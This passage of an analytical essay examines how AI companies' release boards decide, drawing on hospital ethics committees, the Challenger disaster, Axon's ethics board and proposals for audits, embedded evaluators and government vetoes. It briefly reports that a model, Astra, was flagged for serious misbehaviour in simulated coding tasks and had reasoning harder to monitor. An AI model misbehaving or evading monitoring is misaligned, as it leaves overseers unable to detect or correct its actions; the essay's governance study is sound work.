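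The legal compliance document also allows "lighter-touch" evaluations outside full risk assessments. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update its report on its most capable models covered by the EU's AI Act. It won't consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. A company that releases more capable models fast enough could rely on this exception repeatedly.

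An appendix doesn't show how long anyone spent on a review, so this is evidence that the forms are standard, not that the reviewers are careless. An auditor could test whether volume changes the quality of review by comparing busy months with quiet ones. The prediction is wrong if reviewers in busy months still give unusual releases extra time and still raise risks that the form doesn't list.

### Refusals will need clear evidence or outside pressure

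The company's leadership accepts the SAG's recommendation and launches Heron. Leadership might have decided differently if the study had found that beginners were five times as likely to succeed with Heron's help. It might also have delayed the launch if the study had been inconclusive but a rival's chatbot had just helped a poisoner and legislators were asking every AI company about its safeguards.

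An executive who stops a product has to justify the lost sales to investors and to the people who built it. A terrible test result or an angry legislator provides a reason that doesn't depend on the executive's judgement. Without either, leadership will usually prefer to release the product with conditions.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor test results fits this prediction. Reviewers at ordinary technology companies also had the most success when they could point to a law or a public scandal. The evidence was still unclear when OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August, since the company could not rule out the Critical level, but the Hugging Face breach had put it under heavy pressure. Anthropic's precautions for Claude Opus 4 are harder to explain, because the evidence was uncertain and there was no comparable crisis, although Anthropic did release that model.

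After a cancellation, everyone is likely to remember the evidence as clear, so anyone testing the prediction should judge the evidence from documents written before the decision. One well-documented case of a company abandoning a valuable model over disputed results, without outside scrutiny, would weaken the prediction considerably, and several such cases would refute it.

### How little a record of approvals proves

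Suppose the company announces that its SAG has reviewed 20 releases and refused none. That record wouldn't establish either that the SAG is a rubber stamp, as a critic may claim, or that all 20 models were safe, as the company may answer.

If a board refuses each release independently with probability p, the chance of 20 approvals in a row is (1 − p)^20. The 95% upper bound on the refusal rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

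(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%.

A board that refuses as many as one release in seven could therefore approve 20 in a row, but would do so only about 5% of the time. A board that refuses about 6% of proposals, as the Israeli military's did, would do so about 30% of the time.

The calculation assumes 20 independent reviews, but AI models come in families. If the 20 releases belonged to five families and the board always treated members of a family alike, the record would contain only five independent decisions. Even fewer may have been contested. If informed people disagreed about only two of the releases, the other 18 approvals provide almost no evidence of how the board decides contested cases.

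| Independent reviews with no refusals | 95% upper bound on the refusal rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A very low refusal rate would not show that a board was weak, because a board that receives only safe models should approve them all.

An approval record can also hide a board's influence. Suppose product teams at one company start with 26 plans. After talking to safety staff, they abandon six and remove a risky feature from eight others. The board approves the remaining 20. At a second company, teams submit their original 20 plans unchanged, and the board approves them all. Both companies can report 20 approvals out of 20, although safety staff at the first affected 14 plans. Similarly, if the team behind GPT-6.1 withdrew it before the SAG reached a conclusion, the SAG's record would show no refusal.

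This explanation is also convenient for a company whose board does nothing, since the company can always say that the important work happened earlier. Reviewers who have learned what leadership will accept may also stop asking for anything more, which would lead to the same 20 approvals. To tell these cases apart, an auditor would need the first written version of each plan, including the abandoned ones, and some evidence of why the team changed it.

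### Where the comparison with hospitals may mislead

Hospital ethicists who lack medical training often struggle to get doctors to listen. AI safety reviewers are often engineers or scientists who can read the code or repeat a test, so they will probably defer less on matters of fact than these ethicists do. But they may also share the product team's ideas about what counts as good evidence, so disputes about values will probably turn into disputes about tests even more often than in hospitals.

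Unlike hospitals, which have no score at which doctors must stop treating a patient, AI companies set risk thresholds before they know which model will cross them, when no launch is at stake. This should make it easier to refuse to release a model that far exceeds a threshold. When a model is close to a threshold, or the company has set none for that kind of risk, people who disagree about the release have more reason to argue about the score or whether the rules apply.

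A company makes few major releases, so its release board can spend weeks on each one, while a hospital consultant tries to report the same day. The board's reviews should therefore be less routine, though this advantage will shrink as the number of releases grows. Each release is also expensive, and a large team may have spent months on the model. This makes refusal harder and should push the board further towards approving with conditions.

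Nobody at the SAG's meeting represents the people who might die from a weapon made with Heron's help, whereas a patient's family can refuse consent, argue with the doctor or go to court, as Karen Quinlan's parents did. This should make it easier for reviewers to give way, and pressure from journalists and governments should matter more because it partly replaces pressure from a family. But unlike a doctor, who doesn't share the patient's illness, the reviewers and their families could also die in an AI catastrophe.

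Because of these differences, the hospital evidence is more useful for predicting what release boards will argue about than whether their members will defer to people who outrank them.

### The Challenger launch and drifting standards

A board might approve something dangerous even if nobody deferred or kept quiet. Diane Vaughan's study of NASA explains the loss of Challenger this way. The shuttle broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, after rubber seals called O-rings failed to contain hot gas at a joint in one of the booster rockets.

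For years, groupthink was the leading explanation for the Challenger disaster, according to Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*. Vaughan thought such a public disaster would distort people's memories. She told Times Higher Education, in *Risk in the rules*, that she spent years reading NASA's flight readiness documents and studying engineering drawings, and based her interview questions on what she had learned.

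The documents showed engineers finding problems with the O-rings and working on them. The engineers added heat-resistant putty as a further seal, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The shuttle kept returning safely, so NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. It also waived its own requirements for the O-rings, according to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, in which Vaughan says that NASA's people "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

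In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, Vaughan (2015) calls this the normalization of deviance. Engineers repeatedly saw a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, and officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. The next time, they compared the damage with what they had accepted the time before. The standard moved from cautious in 1977 to very risky by 1986, without any single step so large that someone might have refused to take it.

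According to Psych Safety's summary of her book, Vaughan found that nobody broke the rules or knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. She blamed a culture in which tight schedules and budgets had come to seem normal, and a structure that kept people from seeing all the relevant information. Some engineers warned about the cold before the last launch, but they did not have enough data to persuade the managers. This also fits the prediction about tests, since the managers gave more weight to a record of successful flights than to a worry that people could not quantify.

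In the drift version of Heron's story, the biologist speaks freely and the SAG takes her seriously. Its members find that Heron is about 10% riskier than the model already on sale, which has caused no known harm, and they sincerely agree to release it. They later compare the next model with Heron. If each new model is 10% riskier than the one before, every decision looks reasonable, but the eighth new model is more than twice as risky as the model they started with.

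Some of OpenAI's practice could allow this kind of drift. Its safety overview for Astra mostly compared the model with its predecessor. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks, but its reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI acknowledged this, investigated it, explained why it accepted the risk and released the model. That is one turn of Vaughan's cycle, though the decision may have been perfectly reasonable. The next model will be a better test. If it is even harder to monitor and OpenAI compares it only with Astra, the standard will have moved.

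Changes to the tests can make such a shift hard to see. OpenAI has replaced some older safety tests on which its models were already scoring close to the maximum, and it warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable. Replacing them makes sense because an easy test reveals little about a strong model, but outsiders then can't track safety over several years just by comparing scores.

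OpenAI's release rules have also changed. AGORA, a database of AI policies, covers the first version, from December 2023, in its entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. That version allowed OpenAI to release a model only if its risk rating was "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. In 2025 OpenAI dropped the "medium" level. It also stopped rerunning capability tests on the safeguarded model, having called that method "flawed", and now assesses the safeguards themselves. In September 2026 it released Astra, which was rated Critical. The new standard may not be lower, since good safeguards might have brought Astra down to "medium" under the old rule.

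OpenAI published its reasons for the 2025 changes, whereas NASA's engineers didn't realise how far their standard had moved. But NASA also recorded its waivers, so a written record of each change doesn't prevent drift unless someone compares the latest standard with the first.

The two accounts lead to different expectations, so the right evidence could tell them apart.

| Evidence | If reviewers defer or avoid conflict | If standards drift |
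|---|---|---|
| Members' private opinions before the meeting | Some oppose the release | Nearly all support it |
| A new reviewer's reading of ten years of files | Objections that led nowhere | Few objections, but a standard that has moved |
| The effect of giving the board a veto | More refusals | Little change |
| An outside panel's use of the original standard | May agree with the objectors inside | Rejects a model that everyone inside approved |

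Both processes can happen at the same company. A reviewer who gives way once helps to set the standard for the next model, and later reviewers may accept that standard without knowing that anyone objected. In a preface to the new edition of her book, Vaughan describes a similar decision-making process behind the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, 17 years after the Challenger disaster.

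## Design features that kept ethics bodies' authority

A company that wanted its release board to stand up to senior people could change the board's rules, members or access to information. Hospitals, research institutions and technology companies have tried most of these changes. Their experience is fairly good evidence of which features give a board formal power, but much weaker evidence of whether a board will use that power when refusal would cost the institution money or embarrass someone important.

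### Getting disputes in front of the reviewers

The surest way to bring cases to a board is to make referral compulsory, as it is for research ethics boards and at some technology companies. Compulsory referral tends to fail when someone has to decide whether a case must be referred, as in Murati's account of the model that nearly bypassed OpenAI's safety board. Under a stricter rule, every new model and every large internal use of one would go to the board. Only the board could grant exemptions, in writing, so an executive could not exempt a model by reporting what the lawyers thought.

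Letting any employee start a review brings in cases that the rules did not foresee. American hospitals commonly offer this right, but some staff don't know they have it and others are afraid to use it. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes an engineer who finds a severe safety flaw and whose research lead threatens to fire them for speaking up. An ethics board could take the engineer's report to the company's directors. Employees would have to know about and trust this arrangement, and Schuett and colleagues warn that a board could easily make matters worse.

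People also use a service more when they find it helpful. The ethics consultation service at MetroHealth, a public hospital in Cleveland, struggled until it began sending small teams, adapted to each case, to meet with the staff caring for the patient. Requests rose fourfold over three years and then stayed at about that level, according to a summary in *Clinical Ethics Support for Healthcare Personnel* (Rasoal, Skovdahl and colleagues, 2017). The median American service handles three cases a year, so the same increase would bring it to 12.

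In meetings at MetroHealth, the apparent conflict often dissolved as people talked, or the staff came away knowing what to do next. Both are good results for a hospital, but neither required the staff to accept something they opposed, so the growth in requests is evidence of trust rather than authority. A release board could copy the method by assigning two or three reviewers to a model early in its development. The reviewers would hear about problems sooner, though they might also grow attached to the model.

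### Calling a meeting and seeing the files

Fins (2016) argues in *Understanding and Utilizing the Convening Power of Ethics Consultation* that ethicists have overlooked one of their main sources of authority, the ability to get the right people into a room. He attributes this ability to accreditation standards, state law, and the reputation for fairness that a committee earns.

His example is a fictional composite of cases he has known. A young woman on a psychiatric ward is losing weight dangerously, and her psychiatrist wants to move her to a medical ward, but that ward refuses to take her. The psychiatrist tries every normal channel and then asks for an ethics consultation. At the meeting, the ethics consultant invites comments from the nurses and junior doctors, who are not sitting at the table. One of the junior doctors asks whether anyone has checked her heart recently. A new test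 finds an abnormality, and everyone agrees to the transfer.

Nobody had outranked the medical ward, and the decisive question came from someone who might otherwise have kept quiet. However, the consultant already agreed with the psychiatrist and was looking for a medical fact so that he would not have to argue about ethics. If the test had been normal, the ward could have gone on refusing. The power to call a meeting is most useful when the people who disagree are missing a fact, and much less useful when they know the facts and want different things.

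In an AI company, a board with this power could question the engineer who ran a test instead of reading a manager's summary, and could ask for the raw results and the first draft of the release plan. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can already demand information from leadership, but reviewers can only ask for information they suspect exists.

### The Texas committees

In 1999 Texas gave hospital ethics committees control over the protection from lawsuits that doctors wanted. The law covers patients whose doctors think further life support is inappropriate but whose families want it to continue. Pope (2016), in *Texas Advance Directives Act*, explains that doctors elsewhere usually give in to the family because they fear the legal consequences of letting a patient die without consent.

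Under the original Texas procedure, the attending physician referred the dispute to a committee, and the hospital gave the family at least 48 hours' notice of the meeting. If the committee agreed with the physician, the hospital tried to find another provider who would take the patient, and treatment continued for ten days. After that, the physician could stop treatment without liability. In 2023, Texas extended the ten-day period to 25 days.

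The committee can't order a treatment, but it can "grant or veto" the physician's legal protection, according to Texas Alliance for Life, an anti-abortion group that defends the law. This gives the committee formal power over a doctor, who would take a considerable risk by going ahead without its support.

Critics reply that the committees gained this power by siding with hospitals. Pope calls the procedure "far more efficient than it is fair". He accepts that someone has to settle the disputes that talking doesn't resolve (about 5%), and he takes no position on whether doctors should be able to stop treatment without consent. He objects to how the law lets them do it. Five critical care societies also favour settling such disputes through a set procedure, but they rejected the Texas version as not fair enough. Texas Right to Life, another anti-abortion group, says the committees operate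 in "virtual secrecy" and that nobody has collected data on how often hospitals use the law or what happens to the patients.

One doctor, Pickell, told the Texas Medical Association that before ethics committees existed, "The doctor would just decide." On that view, the law added a check. Pope's account of doctors giving in suggests instead that families usually got their way until the law took that power from them. Both may be right about different hospitals or different decades. A committee protects the patient better than a doctor who decides alone, but it leaves the family with less power than a rule that doctors need consent.

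After months of conversations, the doctors treating Tinslee Lewis, a baby in Fort Worth, reached an impasse with her mother and took the dispute to the committee. The committee agreed with the doctors that treatment should stop. Her mother went to court, and in 2020 an appeals court kept the treatment going. One case can't show how the committees usually behave. The charge is plausible but will remain unproven until someone counts how often they refuse a doctor's request, including when the patient's care is costing the hospital a great deal.

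A government could create the same incentives for AI companies by shielding them from lawsuits whenever their release board had approved a model. Companies would then be careful to submit every model, but also to appoint members who would approve it. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes such a shield. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that companies should remain liable for harm even if they comply with AI legislation. The American rule for research ethics boards would be safer to copy, because it makes only a refusal binding.

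### Israel's statutory committees

Israel gave its committees even more explicit authority. Under the Patients' Rights Act of 1996, a hospital ethics committee can allow doctors to treat a patient against the patient's will. Israel's earlier committees were voluntary, with members from many fields, and people valued them for their advice. *Enhancing The Use Of Institutional Ethics Committees In Mental Health Care* explains that the new committees' decisions are binding.

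Five years later, only one-third of Israel's general hospitals had an ethics committee, and most of those were larger hospitals, according to *Hospital ethics committees in Israel*, a national survey by Wenger, Golan and colleagues. A statute that gives committees power does little for patients in hospitals without one. Most American hospitals, by contrast, had set up advisory committees without a federal law requiring them.

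We also know little about how the Israeli committees use their authority. *Hospital Ethics Committees*, a 2025 paper based on interviews with 13 members, still described the committees' practices as largely unknown.

The laws in both Texas and Israel require a doctor to get the committee's approval before overriding someone else. They do much less for a patient who wants to overrule a doctor. Calling a committee's decision "binding" therefore doesn't specify whose plan fails if the committee says no. When an AI release board says no, the plan that fails should be the launch. Anthropic's rules ensure this only when the case for going ahead rests largely on a comparison with rivals.

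### Reasons and dissent on paper

A written explanation lets someone outside the meeting check whether the reviewers considered the right question. Rasoal and colleagues report that an American task force on ethics consultation recommended that services have policies on documentation and on reviewing their own cases. This recommendation is expert opinion, not a test of the policies. The available observations are less encouraging. Research ethics boards often leave out their reasons, and at Northmoor, having to write an explanation discouraged a refusal.

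OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no rule about recording dissent. The company could have members write down their opinions before the meeting and send any dissent, unedited, to the Safety and Security Committee.

A signed dissent may expose its author to retaliation, and Stark found that reviewers were bolder when they were anonymous. A company could reduce this risk by recording the number of dissenters and their arguments without their names, though in a group of five everyone will probably guess who wrote what.

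### What the Axon board achieved by resigning

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had a 12-member AI ethics board that included academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. The board could only advise, but it had some influence for several years. Axon kept facial recognition out of its products and withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media, and members believed they had contributed to both decisions.

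The board spent more than a year considering a proposal for drones armed with Tasers. In the spring of 2022 it voted 8–4 against even a small trial, in which police would use the drone only where it might keep them from having to fire a gun. Members knew the company might proceed anyway, so they also set out the controls that a responsible trial would need. Members had just begun to write a public report.

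On 2 June, less than ten days after a gunman attacked an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive Rick Smith announced that the company would develop Taser drones for schools and other public buildings, with cameras streaming live video. Barry Friedman, who had chaired Axon's ethics board, told The Markup, in *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), that he had "begged Rick" not to go public without consulting the board, as its operating principles required.

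Nine members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned on 6 June 2022. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that Axon had rejected their advice before, but that this was "more than any of us can abide". Axon halted its Taser drone project at once, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). More than a year of deliberation and a clear vote had not stopped it.

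The effect did not last. By April 2023 Axon was again describing robots with "less-lethal" weapons as a long-term opportunity, and in July it bought a company that makes military drones. A spokesman said Axon was still exploring the idea, though it had no product for sale. Axon's website no longer carried the old board's reports. An Axon executive leads the successor council, which advises on a limited number of products each year.

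The members who left could use resignation as pressure only once, and their replacements seem to be less independent. Had they stayed, though, their names would have helped make the drones look respectable. After resigning, they published their objections in full, and a shareholder cited the company's failure to consult them in a proposal to stop the project. Resigning was therefore effective at delaying the plan and publicising the dispute, but it left the members with little control over what happened next.

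Resigning would be harder for a reviewer employed by an AI company than it was for Axon's advisers, who had other jobs. The reviewer would lose a salary and all access to the models. The company could make resignations more informative by promising in advance that departing reviewers may explain their reasons to the directors and, without revealing dangerous details, to the public.

### Secure posts and a line to the directors

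Pope describes three ways for a hospital to reach agreement with a family that refuses to stop treatment. The family may change its mind, another provider may take the patient, or the hospital may have the person who speaks for the patient replaced with someone who agrees with the doctors. Replacement can be proper, for example if a relative is ignoring the patient's known wishes. Company leaders who appoint a release board can similarly replace its members, but they need no such reason. At OpenAI they can wait until a SAG member's one-year term ends.

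A company could protect its reviewers by having the directors appoint them for several years at a time and set their budget. Most of the evidence for this comes from bodies that had no such protection. Google closed an external AI council a week after announcing it, following objections to some of its members. The board of scholars at SmithKline Beecham dissolved when its chair left. These cases show how easily a company can end a body it created, but they don't show that a secure body would have opposed the company. Secure posts also make it harder to remove reviewers who are careless or whose knowledge is out of date.

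Even an advisory board can benefit from reporting directly to the company's directors. Schuett and colleagues point out that directors often work part-time and depend on managers for information, so they need an independent ally inside the company. If the joint safety board had reported directly to OpenAI's directors, they would have learned sooner which GPT-4 features it had approved.

The directors must also be willing and able to act. Schuett and colleagues note that an ethics board usually can't force directors to do anything, and that directors may care more about profit or prestige. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023 but could not make the dismissal last.

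### Two blueprints for AI companies

Schuett and colleagues cover much more than the line to the directors. They divide the design of an AI ethics board into five questions:

- What is the board responsible for?
- What is its legal structure?
- Who sits on it?
- How does it make decisions, and are they binding?
- What resources does it have?

"How to Design an AI Ethics Board" lists options for each design question instead of recommending a single best design. A board could advise the directors, oversee releases, help with risk assessments, review the company's risk management, interpret its principles or receive reports from whistleblowers. It could sit inside the company or be a separate legal entity with a contract. It might be able to veto or at least delay a release. Meta's Oversight Board already makes binding decisions, but about posts on Facebook and Instagram, not AI models.

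They also warn that other teams may check their own work less carefully if they know an ethics board will check it. This would be dangerous if the board had time for only a quick look. Their paper is useful for finding gaps in a company's rules, but it relies on reasoning and a handful of past cases, and nobody has compared companies that chose different designs.

The other proposal is for internal audit, which large companies already use to check their own controls. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose auditors who report to the board of directors and are meant to have unrestricted access to internal information. The auditors would tell the directors whether the company's system for deciding on releases works, but would not make those decisions themselves.

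| What the auditors examine | Example | How quickly the findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Whether a test of dangerous abilities is valid | Quickly | High |
| The systems around it | Whether monitoring detects misuse | Less quickly | Medium |
| Governance | Whether the chief executive can override the safety committee, and how | Slowly | Low |

The last row matters most for a release board. Auditors could collect every decision that a model needed no review, every recommendation that leadership rejected, and the first version of each plan. Gomez and colleagues would also let auditors interview staff, who may know of undocumented attempts to skip a review.

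Frontier companies release a major model about every 110 days, according to the paper, so an annual audit would reach the directors after roughly three more releases. More frequent audits would be more useful but more disruptive. Giving auditors access also creates a security problem, since anyone who can read technical secrets can leak them. Gomez and colleagues suggest keeping a chief auditor on staff and hiring outside specialists who see only what they need. The auditors would still depend on the directors, and a company with tidy procedures but poor judgement could satisfy the auditors.

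### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on every frontier company to give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

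Anthropic began the following month with a team from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. The six-person team can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can still require the team to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This is reasonable for instructions for a cyberattack, but it would be a serious weakness if the company interpreted "sensitive" broadly.

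Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the best argument for this kind of access. Testers who see only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the trouble began much earlier in development. They also can't see whether the company's monitoring covers all its models, or how staff respond to a warning. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do the work, but the facts of the breach support the argument.

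In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with an unqualified no. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has given METR. The last objection is the most serious, because Anthropic invited METR and can end the arrangement, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisors.

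OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the company's agreements with four outside organisations but argued that they fall short of Altman's September pledge to provide the same access that employees have.

These evaluators have an advantage over internal auditors because they can tell the public what they find, but they have less power than a research ethics board because they can't stop anything. If a company goes ahead with a release they criticised, they are in much the same position as Axon's advisers, except that they can publish without resigning.

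### A government that can say no

Amodei has also asked for a check that companies could not withdraw. In June he wrote that the government should have the legal power to block or deter dangerous AI deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed letting the government block risky training too. He also wants the law to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and to impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

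The power to block training would cover models that a release board never sees. With the waiting period, nobody inside the company would have to argue for the delay, so a reviewer who dislikes conflict would not be a weak point. But the company could spend those weeks preparing the launch instead of looking for faults.

Governments have their own reasons to approve a dangerous model. Officials may want it for defence, or may worry that a rival country will develop one first. They may also know far less about the model than the company does, and so depend on the company's reports or on evaluators it chose. Some people also suspect that Anthropic wants strict rules to protect its own lead.

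Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from the Axon board, still thinks that "law needs to be a backstop". The hospital and research evidence partly supports him, since the bodies that could enforce a refusal usually had authority from outside the institution. But a legislature can also give a committee legal force that mostly helps the stronger party, as in Texas and Israel.

### The features ranked

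The table below ranks features by strength of evidence, strongest first. The second column shows only whether a feature gives reviewers a power, such as seeing or stopping a case. The third shows whether reviewers have used that power against the wishes of their institution or someone powerful in it.

| Feature | Evidence that it gives formal power | Evidence of use against the institution's interest |
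|---|---|---|
| 1. Binding refusal | Strong: American research ethics boards, and laws in Texas and Israel | Moderate: research boards have refused trusted colleagues, but nobody has counted refusals in Texas |
| 2. Mandatory referral | Strong for research boards; two-thirds of Israeli hospitals had no committee to refer to | Moderate: boards see cases nobody wanted to raise, then mostly ask for changes |
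| 3. Outside inspection | Moderate: federal audits changed how American research boards work | Weak: the audits mostly improved paperwork, and METR's team started only in October 2026 |
| 4. Any employee can start a review | Moderate: a common rule in American hospitals | Weak: some nurses have called despite fearing for their jobs |
| 5. Power to summon people and documents | Weak to moderate: Fins traces it to accreditation and state law | Weak: his example is fictional, and OpenAI has not said how the SSC uses its power |
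| 6. A line to the directors | Weak: company rules and proposals | Weak: OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, who soon returned |
| 7. Recorded dissent | Weak: Axon's 8–4 vote | Weak: the vote did not stop the company |
| 8. Written reasons | Weak: research boards often leave them out | None known |
| 9. Protected posts and budgets | Weak: mainly cases of bodies that lacked them | None known |
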